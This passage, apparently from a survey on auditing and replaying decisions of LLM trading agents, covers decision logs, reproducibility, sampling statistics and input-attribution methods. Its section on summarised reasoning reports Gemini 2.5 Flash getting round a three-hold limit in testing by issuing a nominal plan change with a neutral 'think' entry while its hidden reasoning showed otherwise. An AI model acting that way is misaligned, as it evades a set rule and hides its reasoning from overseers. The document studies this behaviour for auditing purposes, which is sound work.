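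Vendors update hosted models, so without the model version, a reviewer who reruns the decision and gets a different answer can't tell whether the model has changed. The broker's confirmation can expose errors in the agent's book. In the example, the book shows 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The link from order to intent is useful when something alters the order on its way to the market. TradeArena, the test platform in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, stores the agent's decision, the risk report, the order and the fill separately, so a reviewer can see what the agent proposed and what the risk layer changed.

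Ren and colleagues say that reconstructing a decision requires five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. None of the studies they reviewed records more than three. A design called Authority-Inference Separation, in which software must authorise each order that the model proposes, records the approvals but not the reasoning. Two systems that track agents' trades, Alpha Arena and NextFund, record the reasoning but neither the approvals nor the model configuration.

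One person did this coding, using summaries instead of the full papers for many studies, and Ren and colleagues call it provisional. Their rules were also strict, since a paper that only names its model gets no credit for recording the version. The finding covers only published research, and funds and brokers may keep fuller records privately.

### What a log can settle

A good log can rule out causes. If the agent placed an order at 10:02 and a headline reached it at 10:04, that headline did not cause the order. The log has to record when the headline reached the agent, because a headline published at 10:01 could still arrive after the agent placed the order. It also has to cover every route by which news could reach the agent, including any search tool.

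A decision log does not show when an agent draws on what its model memorized in training. Ren and colleagues describe research in which models recalled exact index levels and returns from before their training cutoff, even when told not to. In a backtest, which runs an agent on past data, the agent may therefore know what happened next even though nobody supplied that information.

Logs can also help a reviewer trace a false belief. In the Nvidia example, the reviewer starts from the loss, follows the links back from the Day 5 order to the note and then to the headline, and finds that the headline was never in the original feed. The reviewer can also follow the links forward from the note, which lead to the Day 3 and Day 5 orders but not to the Day 4 bond trade. No design in the survey records which later decisions relied on which belief, so nobody could yet trace a belief this way in the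 systems it covers.

Even such links don't show that the agent relied on the note. The link between the note and the Day 5 order establishes only that the note was in the agent's context. The agent might have bought the shares anyway because the price was rising. The links still give the reviewer a list of orders that the headline could have affected, which is very useful after an incident.

A third use is checking the agent's claims against the evidence it had. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that runs alongside an agent, copies the session transcript unchanged, and uses ordinary software to sort it into messages, tool calls and results. A language model then groups these records into pieces of work and connects them with labelled arrows such as *uses*, *produces*, *checked_by* and *supports*. A reviewer can follow the arrows from the agent's final claim back to the files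 and commands behind it.

They demonstrated the tool on two sessions, neither in finance. In one, an agent added a route-finding function to a software library. After its first version passed the tests, the agent checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points and added a safeguard with its own test. The agent's final report mentioned one passing run, while the graph let a reviewer see which test covered which behaviour. A reviewer of a trade might similarly find that "strong earnings" came from a headline and that the agent never opened the company's results.

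Kim and colleagues warn that everything above the copied records is a model's interpretation, which can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They did not measure how often this happens. A *supports* arrow means that the evidence justifies the claim, not that it led the agent to act.

### Checking a real justification

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025) includes enough detail about one trade for a reader to do this kind of check by hand. Nof1, an AI lab, ran a contest called Alpha Arena in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money in perpetual futures, contracts that allow leveraged bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall. The models had no news and no tools. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, indicators and account data, and returned an action with a short justification, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and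 an exit plan. The trades took place on a public exchange where outsiders could verify them.

On 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, with a confidence of 0.72. Its justification cited momentum indicators: an RSI of 62.5, which it said left room for the price to rise, and a positive MACD of 116.5. It also described the price as "well above" its 20-period average and the four-hour chart as recovering from "oversold".

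The indicator figures match the prompt, but some of the wording overstates what they show. The price was 107,982.5 and the average 107,776.85, a gap of less than 0.2%. Traders conventionally call an RSI below 30 oversold, and the lowest four-hour reading in the prompt was 35.8. The MACD that Claude cited came from the three-minute data. The four-hour MACD in the same prompt was −1,126, which is bearish, and neither the justification nor the longer reasoning trace mentions it.

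The log shows that the justification left out a contrary indicator, but not whether Claude overlooked that indicator or judged it unimportant, or whether the indicators it cited had any effect. In the published output, the buy signal, leverage and quantity come before the justification. If Claude wrote them in that order, the justification can't have influenced them, though the earlier reasoning trace could have.

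Claude set a profit target when it opened the position, then held it through 443 consecutive evaluations, over nearly 16 hours, until the price crossed the target and the position closed automatically. The justification field was empty at the last evaluation before the sale, so someone asking why the agent sold would have to go back to the record of the purchase.

The public record is also incomplete, because Nof1 published the market data sent to the models but not the system prompt, which contained instructions on fees, position sizing and output format. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the trade's size came from Claude and how much from those instructions.

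The logged confidence scores are hard to interpret too. Nof1 reported during the season that Qwen 3 routinely gave the highest scores and GPT-5 the lowest, and that the scores seemed unrelated to performance. But according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen finished first with $12,231 and GPT-5 last with $4,126. Six accounts over 16 days are too little evidence to establish whether higher confidence goes with better trading, let alone whether 0.72 was a sensible score for one bitcoin purchase.

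### An input in the log may not have been used

While preparing the contest, Nof1 found that a model can receive correct data and still misread it. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, with notes that explained the order. Several models still read the prices from oldest to newest and inferred the wrong market state. A reviewer would have found accurate, correctly labelled prices in those logs and could easily have assumed that the models had read them in the right order.

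Comparing the logs of two agents can narrow down where their decisions diverge. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NextFund*, saved each stage of a trading process in which analyst agents produce signals and a manager agent turns them into a portfolio. They compared two of the eight models they ran it with, Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.5-Flash, on seven US stocks over the first quarter of 2026. On a sample of days, the two sets of analysts agreed on about 92.9% of comparable signals. The managers' choices to buy, sell or hold agreed on only 36.4% of the 448 stock-days.

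Even that 36.4% is close to chance. Kimi chose to hold 396 times, buy 29 times and sell 23 times, while Qwen's counts were 152, 160 and 136. Two managers choosing independently in those proportions would agree on

$$\frac{396\times152+29\times160+23\times136}{448^2}\approx 33.9\%$$

of stock-days. Similar analysis led to decisions that had almost nothing in common beyond what the two models' general habits would produce.

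The logs show that the split occurred at the manager's step, but not why. Once the managers had made different trades, they had different holdings and cash, and the platform can also give an agent past decisions as memory. These differences in context could have caused some of the later disagreement. The managers' written reasons may not resolve this, since Li and colleagues caution that such rationales can be incomplete or only loosely related to the model's computation.

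Another approach is to count what agents mention. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days in US stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. A separate language model read each day's reasoning and marked whether it referred to the agent's holdings, past prices or news. News came up most often in both markets. But the agents had received all three kinds of information, and an agent could discuss a headline at length while basing its allocation on prices. Using the counts to rank each input's influence therefore assumes that the agents' stated reasoning reflects how they made their decisions.

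Yu and colleagues also tested whether the decisions had anything to do with current conditions. They replaced each day's holdings with the agent's holdings from $k$ days earlier and recalculated the cumulative return, $CR$:

$$\Delta_k = CR^{(k)}-CR^{(0)}.$$

The researchers reasoned that if the agents were choosing at random, delayed trades should do about as well as immediate ones. On Polymarket, returns fell by about 2% as the delay grew. In stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%, but longer delays reduced them. The researchers concluded that the agents were not guessing.

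The Polymarket result is some evidence for that conclusion, but the stock result is weak evidence. Yu and colleagues' formula, as written, covers all 50 days with no delay but only 18 days with a delay of 16. Every model made money in stocks over the period, so dropping days could by itself lower the total. The test also can't separate the effects of different inputs. An agent that read only the latest prices and ignored every headline could show the same loss from delay.

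### Finding the step that went wrong

After a bad trade, people may want to use the log to find out which agent made the mistake and at which step. The Who&When benchmark tests this on failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Ren and colleagues report that the benchmark's best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of failed runs but the right step in only 14.2%.

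*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested five recent models on 218 failed runs from three agent systems, none of them a trading system. The models identified the responsible component in 16.1% to 41.7% of runs and the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3%, so even the best missed the decisive step about three quarters of the time. Because Who&When used a different collection of runs, these scores don't show whether performance has improved or declined since then. Zhu and Pu also shortened each request in the logs to 3,000 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

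The main experiment used artificial runs in which the source of the fault was known. A group of components has to update record A, but one of them selects a valid reference to record B. Several steps later, the system looks up the reference and successfully updates B, and a final check finds the mismatch. With the full log, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each located the faulty step in 97.2% of runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max located it in 33.8%.

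Zhu and Pu then reduced the logs to what common monitoring formats can hold, such as event types, tool calls and statuses. The models still detected failures almost perfectly, but no model found the source of the failure in more than 0.5% of runs. About 98% of their answers named the update of record B, where the damage became visible. The equivalent mistake in the Nvidia example would be blaming the Day 5 order for a fault that entered with the headline on Day 1.

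Every model's score fell to zero when the researchers removed only the record of which reference each component had selected. This is partly because the runs come in pairs that differ only in where the fault entered. Without that record, the two logs in a pair are identical, so no one could score above 50%. The models scored even lower because they nearly always chose the step where the system looked up the reference. More detail didn't always help, since four of the five models did as well or better after the researchers removed the tool inputs and state changes.

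In a separate test, the models could answer that the evidence was insufficient, which was the only correct answer for some pairs of identical logs. When those logs were rich in other detail, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max still named a single source every time. GPT-5.5 did so in 87.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and Claude Opus 5 in 12.5%. Telling the models to rule out alternative explanations before answering lowered the rates for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to 38.9%, 13.9% and zero, but didn't help the other two models. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol more likely to withhold an answer when the log did contain one, raising that rate from 24.3% to 34.0%. A fund that gives its logs to a language model for diagnosis could easily get a definite answer that the logs don't support.

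### When the log contains only a summary of the reasoning

A firm that uses a hosted model can log only what the provider returns, which may not include the model's full reasoning. Kim and colleagues recorded sessions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and list "reasoning summaries when present" among the contents of its transcripts. Even an exact copy of such a transcript may therefore contain only a summary of the reasoning, or none. The reasoning returned can vary with the provider, the model and the settings, so the log should record whether it is complete, summarized or absent.

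If a summary cites earnings but not the broker's upgrade, a reviewer can't tell whether the full reasoning also left out the upgrade or the summary dropped it. A summary also makes it harder to measure an input's direct effect later, because nobody can hold the full reasoning fixed if only the summary survives.

A short reasoning field can leave out important parts of a model's reasoning, as happened during Nof1's development work. In one test version, Gemini 2.5 Flash could hold a position no more than three times in a row and had to fill in a one-line "think" field. Its internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then issued a change of trading plan, wrote something neutral in the "think" field, and went back to holding. Nof1 could see the mismatch because it had both texts. A reviewer with only the "think" field would have seen an ordinary change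 of plan.

### Why more records may not help

Suppose the fund's log covers 200 orders. In 100 of them the approval agent saw both an upgrade and strong earnings, and it approved 90. In the other 100 it saw neither and approved 10. At least three kinds of agent fit those numbers:

| What the agent responds to | Both | Upgrade only | Earnings only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
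| Earnings | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The three agents differ only on orders with one input and not the other, and the log has no such orders. Another thousand orders with both inputs or neither wouldn't help distinguish the agents. If the fund had logged only the orders that reached the broker, the log would also have no refusals to compare them with.

The log would eventually include orders with only an upgrade, but those orders might be unusual in other ways. A broker who upgrades a company after weak earnings may have heard about a takeover bid, and the agent may have approved the order because of the bid. Agents also choose some of their own inputs. An agent already inclined to buy may search for favourable research, and the log would then show favourable research before most purchases even if it never changed a decision.

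An investigator who can run the agent can delete the upgrade from one of the 100 orders that had both inputs, instead of waiting for an order that has only the other input. Deleting it would lower the approval rate to 0.1 if the agent responds to upgrades alone, and leave it at 0.9 in the other two cases.

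## Rerunning a decision, unchanged and under a changed prompt

Anyone who reruns the approval agent has to decide what data its tools will return. In a live rerun, the tools can return new data, so the agent may refuse the order this time only because the share price has moved. In a controlled replay, the investigator supplies the recorded data and tool responses, so the agent sees the market as it stood when the order first came in. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, a framework for repeat tests of agents in finance, stresses that these designs test different things. A live rerun shows what the agent would do with the order today, while a controlled replay shows whether it would make the same decision on the same information.

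### What to hold fixed

An investigator has to hold more than the tool responses fixed. Khatchadourian also lists the prompt, the model and the service that runs it, the tool definitions, the rule for when the agent stops, and the parser, which is the code that turns the model's text into a recorded decision. For example, an old parser might record "approve, but at a smaller size" as an approval and a new one might record it as a refusal, so the decision would change even though the model wrote the same words.

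*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, recommends freezing the whole context that the software built for the model, including memory and retrieved documents. If the approval agent has since saved a note that the trade lost money, a replay that includes the note tests an agent that already knows the outcome. If the agent's tools can change something, such as a simulated account, the investigator also has to reset it after every run. Otherwise the second run starts with the shares the first one bought.

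A rerun should take its settings from the request the software sent, because the logged settings can be wrong. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests did not include a temperature.

Providers also restrict what outsiders can control. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 that sets a non-default temperature. Recorded reasoning is even harder to reuse. According to Anthropic, earlier models can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, and the service also checks whether anything before that model's reasoning has changed. That check could interfere with measuring a direct effect, which requires deleting the upgrade while keeping the agent's later reasoning.

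### Calls with no recorded answer

During a replay the agent may make a call that it didn't make the first time, such as asking for thirty days of prices instead of five. Khatchadourian warns that a canned list of responses is therefore not enough, and that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unmatched calls.

The best option is usually an archive that can supply what the tool would have returned at the time of the original decision. Without one, the investigator can stop the run and mark it unresolved. Returning an error lets the run finish, but the agent may treat the failed lookup as a reason for caution. Asking another model to invent a plausible response is worse, because the verdict may depend on what that model made up.

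Unresolved runs should stay in the count. If 12 of 20 replays end in approval, 2 end in refusal, and 6 stop at an unmatched call, dropping the six gives an approval rate of 86%. But those six are the runs in which the agent asked for more information, so they may be the doubtful ones. The rate across all 20 could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, depending on how the six would have ended.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee repetition

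Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable next token. In an example from Hydari and Iqbal, a support agent choosing among four actions looks up the order with probability 0.637 at a temperature of 1 and 0.869 at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the most probable action. A fixed seed makes the software use the same sequence of random numbers each time. If the model, context, software and arithmetic are all identical, a run with a fixed seed will repeat exactly, even at a high temperature.

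On a hosted service, a rerun may not repeat exactly the same arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the last digit. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make model output repeatable, explains that the chips add numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but if the two most likely tokens have nearly equal scores, they can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes this happening at temperature zero when the same prompt runs alone and then as part of a batch.

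Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), say that nearly all hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt, mainly because the load on the servers changes. When a trade is a close call, an agent's decision may therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at that moment, which no customer's decision log will contain.

Model providers do not promise exact repetition in their documentation. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" when customers fix the seed and every other parameter, and it describes a fingerprint they can use to spot changes in the system behind the model. Microsoft's *reproducible output* adds that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint both match. A fund that runs its own model can get more repeatable outputs by using serving software that fixes the order of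 the arithmetic and accepts a seed for each request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such software, which runs about 34% slower on average in this mode.

Temperature zero may also be the wrong setting for learning how the deployed agent behaves. If an agent runs at a temperature of 1 and approves an order 60% of the time, it might approve every time at zero, because "approve" is always the more probable word. Someone who reran it at zero would report a completely reliable decision. The investigator therefore has to keep the agent's original settings. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that the rounding differences can also affect runs above temperature zero, since they shift the probabilities from which the software samples.

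### The same decision by different routes

Khatchadourian's study covers 2,957 runs of agents on two invented financial tasks, neither of them trading. In one, the agent investigates an alert about a transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, the agent fixes, escalates or quarantines a faulty data record, such as one with a negative trade price. The study tested 12 configurations, each pairing a model with one of the tasks. One configuration used no tools. Models running locally handled each case eight times, and hosted models handled each case three times.

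The main measure is case unanimity, the share of cases on which every repeated run gave the same result. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tool sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data records | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
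| Gemini 2.0 Flash, alerts | 3 | 68% | 88% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet usually reached the same decision about a data record, but it used the same sequence of tool calls in only about a quarter of the cases. On some alerts, GPT-OSS repeated its tool sequence more often than its decision, including three where the sequence never varied but the decision did. GPT-OSS ran locally at temperature zero with a fixed seed, yet its recorded decision still changed on 7 of the 50 alerts.

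The table shows the decisions that the parser recorded. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in the model's output, it defaulted to "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data records. The logs don't show when this happened, so some of the agreement could come from these defaults.

One of Sonnet's cases, a record with a negative trade price, shows how serious that could be. The recorded decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, even though in the first run the agent called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. The agent made five tool calls in every run, and the software allowed five turns. If it made one call per turn, it may have run out of turns before stating a decision.

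Another fault in the logs was that the software rewrote them for cases where the decision changed between runs and left the lists of tool outputs empty, which removed information that might have explained the change. The revised study also drops a third task, on portfolios, because its totals and labels were inconsistent. Some correlations and projections from earlier presentations are gone too. Articles that quote figures from an earlier version may include results that Khatchadourian has since withdrawn.

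### Newer models and fuller records

A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), avoids the parser problem by treating unreadable output as missing. It ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 cases from the same two kinds of task, and recorded the inputs to each tool call as well as the tool's name. After exclusions, 570 of the 600 runs remained. The agreement rate for decisions was 95.1% for Terra and 94.2% for Sonnet 5, but for full tool paths, including inputs and results, it was only 51.5% and 45.0%.

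These higher figures use a more lenient measure than the older Sonnet's 84%. They give the average share of runs that produced each case's most common result. If one run in three differs, the case scores zero under unanimity but two-thirds under this measure. On the data records, the older Sonnet's 84% unanimity corresponds to 94.7% agreement. Sonnet 5's 94.2% agreement could mean that as many as 17% of its cases had a run that differed.

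Recording the inputs revealed differences that the tool names alone would not have shown. In one case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated each time. But in the first run it searched for earlier fixes under a slightly different name and found nothing, while the searches in the other two runs returned a summary of 50 past cases that had ended in escalation. If this had been a trade, telling a client that the agent acted on precedent would have been true for those two runs but false for the first.

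Records can also agree when the recording is faulty. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from every record of 48 runs whose paths had repeated perfectly. Agreement stayed at 100% because the records were all missing the same thing. Comparing them with a separate record, made as each tool finished, revealed every deletion.

A decision that repeats across reruns can still be wrong. The study also tested two models as gates that allow, block or send for review the actions a banking agent proposes, a job much like the approval agent's. In 108 invented situations with known correct answers, the more consistent gate was the less accurate one. That gate, which picks from a fixed list of categories, gave consistent answers 98.7% of the time, but only 54.5% of its responses were correct. The other, a general language model, was consistent 93.1% of the time and correct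 in 82.6% of its responses.

### How many reruns are enough

The number of runs affects unanimity even when the agent stays the same. If an agent approves an order with probability 0.9, independently each time, the chance that $k$ runs all agree is

$$0.9^k+0.1^k,$$

which is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. Khatchadourian uses this example to argue that comparisons should match the number of runs. In the table above, GPT-OSS had eight chances to disagree with itself on each alert and Sonnet had three, so their scores of 86% and 82% don't show how much more consistent GPT-OSS was.

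Three approvals in a row are weak evidence of a reliable decision. An agent that approves only 37% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of approving three times in a row. Even ten approvals in a row are consistent with a refusal rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Comparing two prompts takes more runs than most people would guess. Suppose the fund runs the same order ten times under each prompt and gets nine approvals with the old wording and six with the new. That looks like a large drop. But there were 15 approvals in 20 runs, and if the wording made no difference, those 15 could have fallen between the two prompts in any way. The chance that the first ten runs would contain exactly nine of them is

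$$\frac{\binom{10}{9}\binom{10}{6}}{\binom{20}{15}}=\frac{2100}{15504}\approx 0.135.$$

Adding the 0.016 chance of ten out of ten gives 0.152. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this to about 0.30. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and a $p$-value of 0.30 means that a gap at least this large would occur in three out of ten comparisons even if the rewording had no effect.

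To plan a better test, choose the difference worth detecting, the tolerable risk of a false alarm, and the chance of finding the difference if it exists. For true approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with average $\bar p$, a false-alarm risk of 5% and an 80% chance of detection, the standard approximation for the number of runs per prompt is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

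With rates of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives 31.5, which rounds up to 32 runs per prompt. A common correction for small samples raises it to 38. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. In the earlier example, deleting the broker's upgrade lowered the approval rate from 0.90 to 0.85, and detecting that difference would take about 686 runs with the upgrade and 686 without it.

All of these runs concern one order. To learn how a new prompt affects its orders generally, the fund should run many different orders under both prompts, because another hundred runs of the same order won't show how the prompt affects the others. The fund should also decide in advance which rewordings to test, because if it tests twenty that have no effect, one on average will still look significant at the 5% level.

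People also tend to investigate surprising decisions, which reruns often fail to reproduce. If the agent approves a certain kind of doubtful order 10% of the time and someone asks about one it approved, it will refuse that order in about nine out of ten reruns. The original approval was an unusual draw, but someone could easily mistake the refusals for a change in the agent. Even exact rates leave a range of possible answers about that one approval, as the earlier bounds showed.

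### Wording, order and format

Changes that should not matter can alter a model's financial choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, where one option might be a 70% chance of $100. They varied which gamble came first, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Each model answered every version ten times.

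The models fell into two groups. Models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and the order barely affected them. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were strongly affected by the order and by the switch between gains and losses. Ge and colleagues ran each version only ten times, but found that 50 runs made little difference to the overall pattern. A bigger limitation is that all the versions came from just three pairs of gambles.

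The researchers also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, which is closer to the price history a trading agent reads. This made every leading model less likely to follow the average payoff, with a modest change in the reasoning models and a very large one in the conversational models. A fund that replaces a sentence about a stock's past returns with a table of those returns may therefore get different decisions from the same facts.

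Purely technical formatting can also change a decision. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took 44 situations that the two banking gates had faced and renamed the identifiers of the tool calls, rearranged the layout of the data, or did both. The gates' verdicts vary a little even on identical inputs, so he subtracted that variation. Changing the layout alone altered the fixed-list gate's verdicts 8.3 percentage points more often than the language model's, and making both changes widened the gap to 10 points. Nof1 had a similar problem with the order of its price lists.

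Another test from the same study is relevant to any firm where one agent approves another's proposals. A banking agent had proposed a customer referral after the offer had expired, and the gate's input included the expiry date, the current date and the agent's reasoning. The fixed-list gate allowed the referral in 18 of 20 runs with the reasoning included, but in only 1 of 20 with it removed. The language model blocked it every time. This is one case, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so the content of the reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Still, someone who replays an approval without the proposer's rationale may be testing a very different decision.

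### Asking for an explanation can change the choice

Ge and colleagues asked models for a choice alone, a choice with a one-sentence justification, or a choice with a short mathematical justification, and measured how closely each model's choices followed the average payoff. For most models, asking for one sentence brought the choices closer to the average payoff, while asking for the mathematical justification often undid some of that improvement. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from the average payoff with either kind of justification. The choices of two reasoning models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, hardly changed, but those of a third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did.

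The experiment did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it. Even a request for a later explanation might change the choice, because the request is already in the prompt when the model chooses.

The result means that a fund changes its agent when it adds a "reason" field to the output, even if it only wants better records. The fund should compare approval rates with and without the field before adopting it. An investigator also shouldn't rerun an old decision with "explain your reasoning" added to the prompt and treat the answer as an account of the original. The new run may reach a different verdict, and even if the verdict is the same, the prompt was different. Asking for the reasoning in a separate call, after the agent has given its verdict under the original prompt, doesn't affect that verdict, but the answer is then a post-hoc explanation.

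### Answering what-if questions with a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses which changes to test. AXIS has so far explained only simulated driving. When a user asks, for example, why a car changed lanes, the model reads a description of the scene and tells the simulator to alter it. The model might remove another car, add one, or make a car do something different at a given moment. The simulator plays out the altered scene, and the model uses the result to draft an explanation and choose its next test. After at most ten rounds, the model writes a final answer.

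In one scenario, an orange car cuts in front of a blue one and slows to turn, and the blue car moves left. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrote that the orange car had moved ahead and created space, but with AXIS it correctly wrote that the blue car had changed lanes to avoid being held up.

Over ten scenarios, AXIS raised the average correctness score with all five language models tested, for example from 3.00 to 3.23 out of 5 with GPT-4.1 and from 3.59 to 4.23 with o4-mini. These scores probably overstate its advantage, because another language model did the grading, with no human subjects, and Gyevnár and colleagues reported the best-scoring explanation from each set of rounds, which gave AXIS several attempts against the baseline's one. The explanations were also meant to help a reader predict the car's next action, but AXIS improved those predictions with two models and worsened them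 with three.

AXIS did poorly when a driver behaved irrationally or another car was hidden from view. The models never tested what would happen if someone drove irrationally, seemingly because they treated every driver as sensible. A similar system for trading might test whether the agent responded to the earnings or the upgrade, but not whether it had misread a date.

An investigator can also change a step partway through a recorded run. In a firm of agents, for example, the investigator could replace the trader's rationale with a neutral description of the order and let the risk team and the manager continue from there. If approvals become much rarer over enough runs, the rationale influenced the outcome. But a change that prevents a bad trade doesn't prove that the fault was at that step, since a change somewhere else might have prevented it too.

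### When the market reacts to the order

The driving simulator had at most five cars and controlled all of them with known planning methods. A market has many traders whose methods outsiders don't know, and those traders may respond to the agent's own order.

For a single approval this makes no difference, because the agent decides before the market can react. It matters when asking what would have happened next. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares at $50.00, 400 at $50.05 and 500 at $50.10. The agent's order for 1,000 shares buys all of the first two batches and 300 of the third, at an average price of $50.05, and the cheapest remaining offer is $50.10. If the agent had refused the order, the cheapest offer would still have been $50.00. A replay of the refusal that continued with the recorded prices would show the agent a price rise caused by its original purchase.

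The fund can easily undo that arithmetic if it has a record of the offers, but it is harder to account for how other traders reacted. After the real purchase, some sellers may have raised their prices, and some buyers may have taken the rise as a sign of good news and bought too. The recorded data contain only their reactions to an order of 1,000 shares, so whoever builds a simulator has to assume how they would have reacted to an order of 300 shares, or to no order.

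The error is probably negligible for a small order in a heavily traded stock, so a replay with recorded prices is a reasonable approximation for the next few decisions. The error grows with the size of the order and the length of the replay, because each simulated trade would have changed the prices the agent saw before its next one. If many customers run similar agents on the same model, a changed prompt could alter all of their orders at once, and prices recorded under the old prompt would be a poor guide to the resulting market.

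## Experiments that change or remove inputs

The simplest way to measure an input's influence is to replay the recorded order with and without that input and compare the approval rates. More elaborate methods build on this comparison and differ in what they remove, what they replace it with, and what they measure.

### Setting up the measurement

The investigator first divides the agent's inputs into units. A unit could be a word, a sentence, a data field such as the closing price, a whole article, a tool or, in a team of agents, another agent. The choice of units affects the scores. If the agent read ten articles about the same strong earnings, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all ten would stop the trade. An input left off the list gets no score, so an investigator who lists only market data won't discover that the agent traded because of a standing instruction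 to approve small orders.

The investigator must also choose what replaces a removed unit. The replacement can change the score a great deal, as in the earlier example of missing and poor earnings, so the investigator should settle on it before the first rerun.

Of the quantities an investigator could measure, the approval rate over repeated runs is closest to what people ask about. If the model gives its verdict immediately and the investigator can see its token probabilities, the probability of "approve" gives the same information in one call. If the agent reasons first, the investigator has to run it repeatedly, because the probability of its verdict depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

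Sampling noise can easily hide a small effect, such as the drop from 0.90 to 0.85 that takes about 686 runs per version to detect. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that the Shapley value's guarantees assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input. When outputs are sampled, even an input with no effect will usually get a score slightly above or below zero. Comparing two batches of runs with unchanged inputs shows how large a score noise alone can produce.

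### Scoring words, sentences and tools

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, score the words of a prompt. They delete different combinations of words, have the model answer each shortened prompt, and measure how similar each answer is to the original one. A word's score is the average similarity for prompts that contain it minus the average for prompts that don't:

$$\hat\phi_i=\overline{\text{sim}}(\text{prompts with } i)-\overline{\text{sim}}(\text{prompts without } i).$$

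The method always tests every single-word deletion, then adds a random sample of other combinations. The result can depend heavily on that sample. For the approval rates in the earlier table, the formula gives the upgrade 0.375 if it covers all eight combinations, which happens to equal the Shapley value, but only $0.875-0.85=0.025$ if it covers just the single deletions. A 100-word prompt has about $10^{30}$ combinations, so any practical sample covers almost none of them.

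Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested the method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones, compared with 0.017 higher when scores were assigned at random. The method did better than chance, but random scores should have shown no gap, so part of the 0.033 may be noise.

For a trade, the method should score each deletion by its effect on the agent's decision, not by how similar the answers are. Suppose the agent writes "Approve: earnings are strong and the price is rising", and after a deletion it writes the same sentence with "Refuse" at the start. Eight of the nine words match, so the similarity on plain word counts is 0.89, although the decision has reversed. TokenSHAP gives rarer words more weight, which helps a little. An agent that still approved but gave completely different reasons would get a much lower similarity.

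*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) applies a similar method to tools. The agent answers the same request with different sets of tools available, and a tool scores highly if the answers change a lot without it. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and up to eight tools, a stock-price tool scored between 0.79 and 0.84 across three repetitions of a stock query. Removing the top-scoring tool lowered similarity to the original answer by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool. This is a weak check, because the method calculates the scores from the same removals and the same similarity measure.

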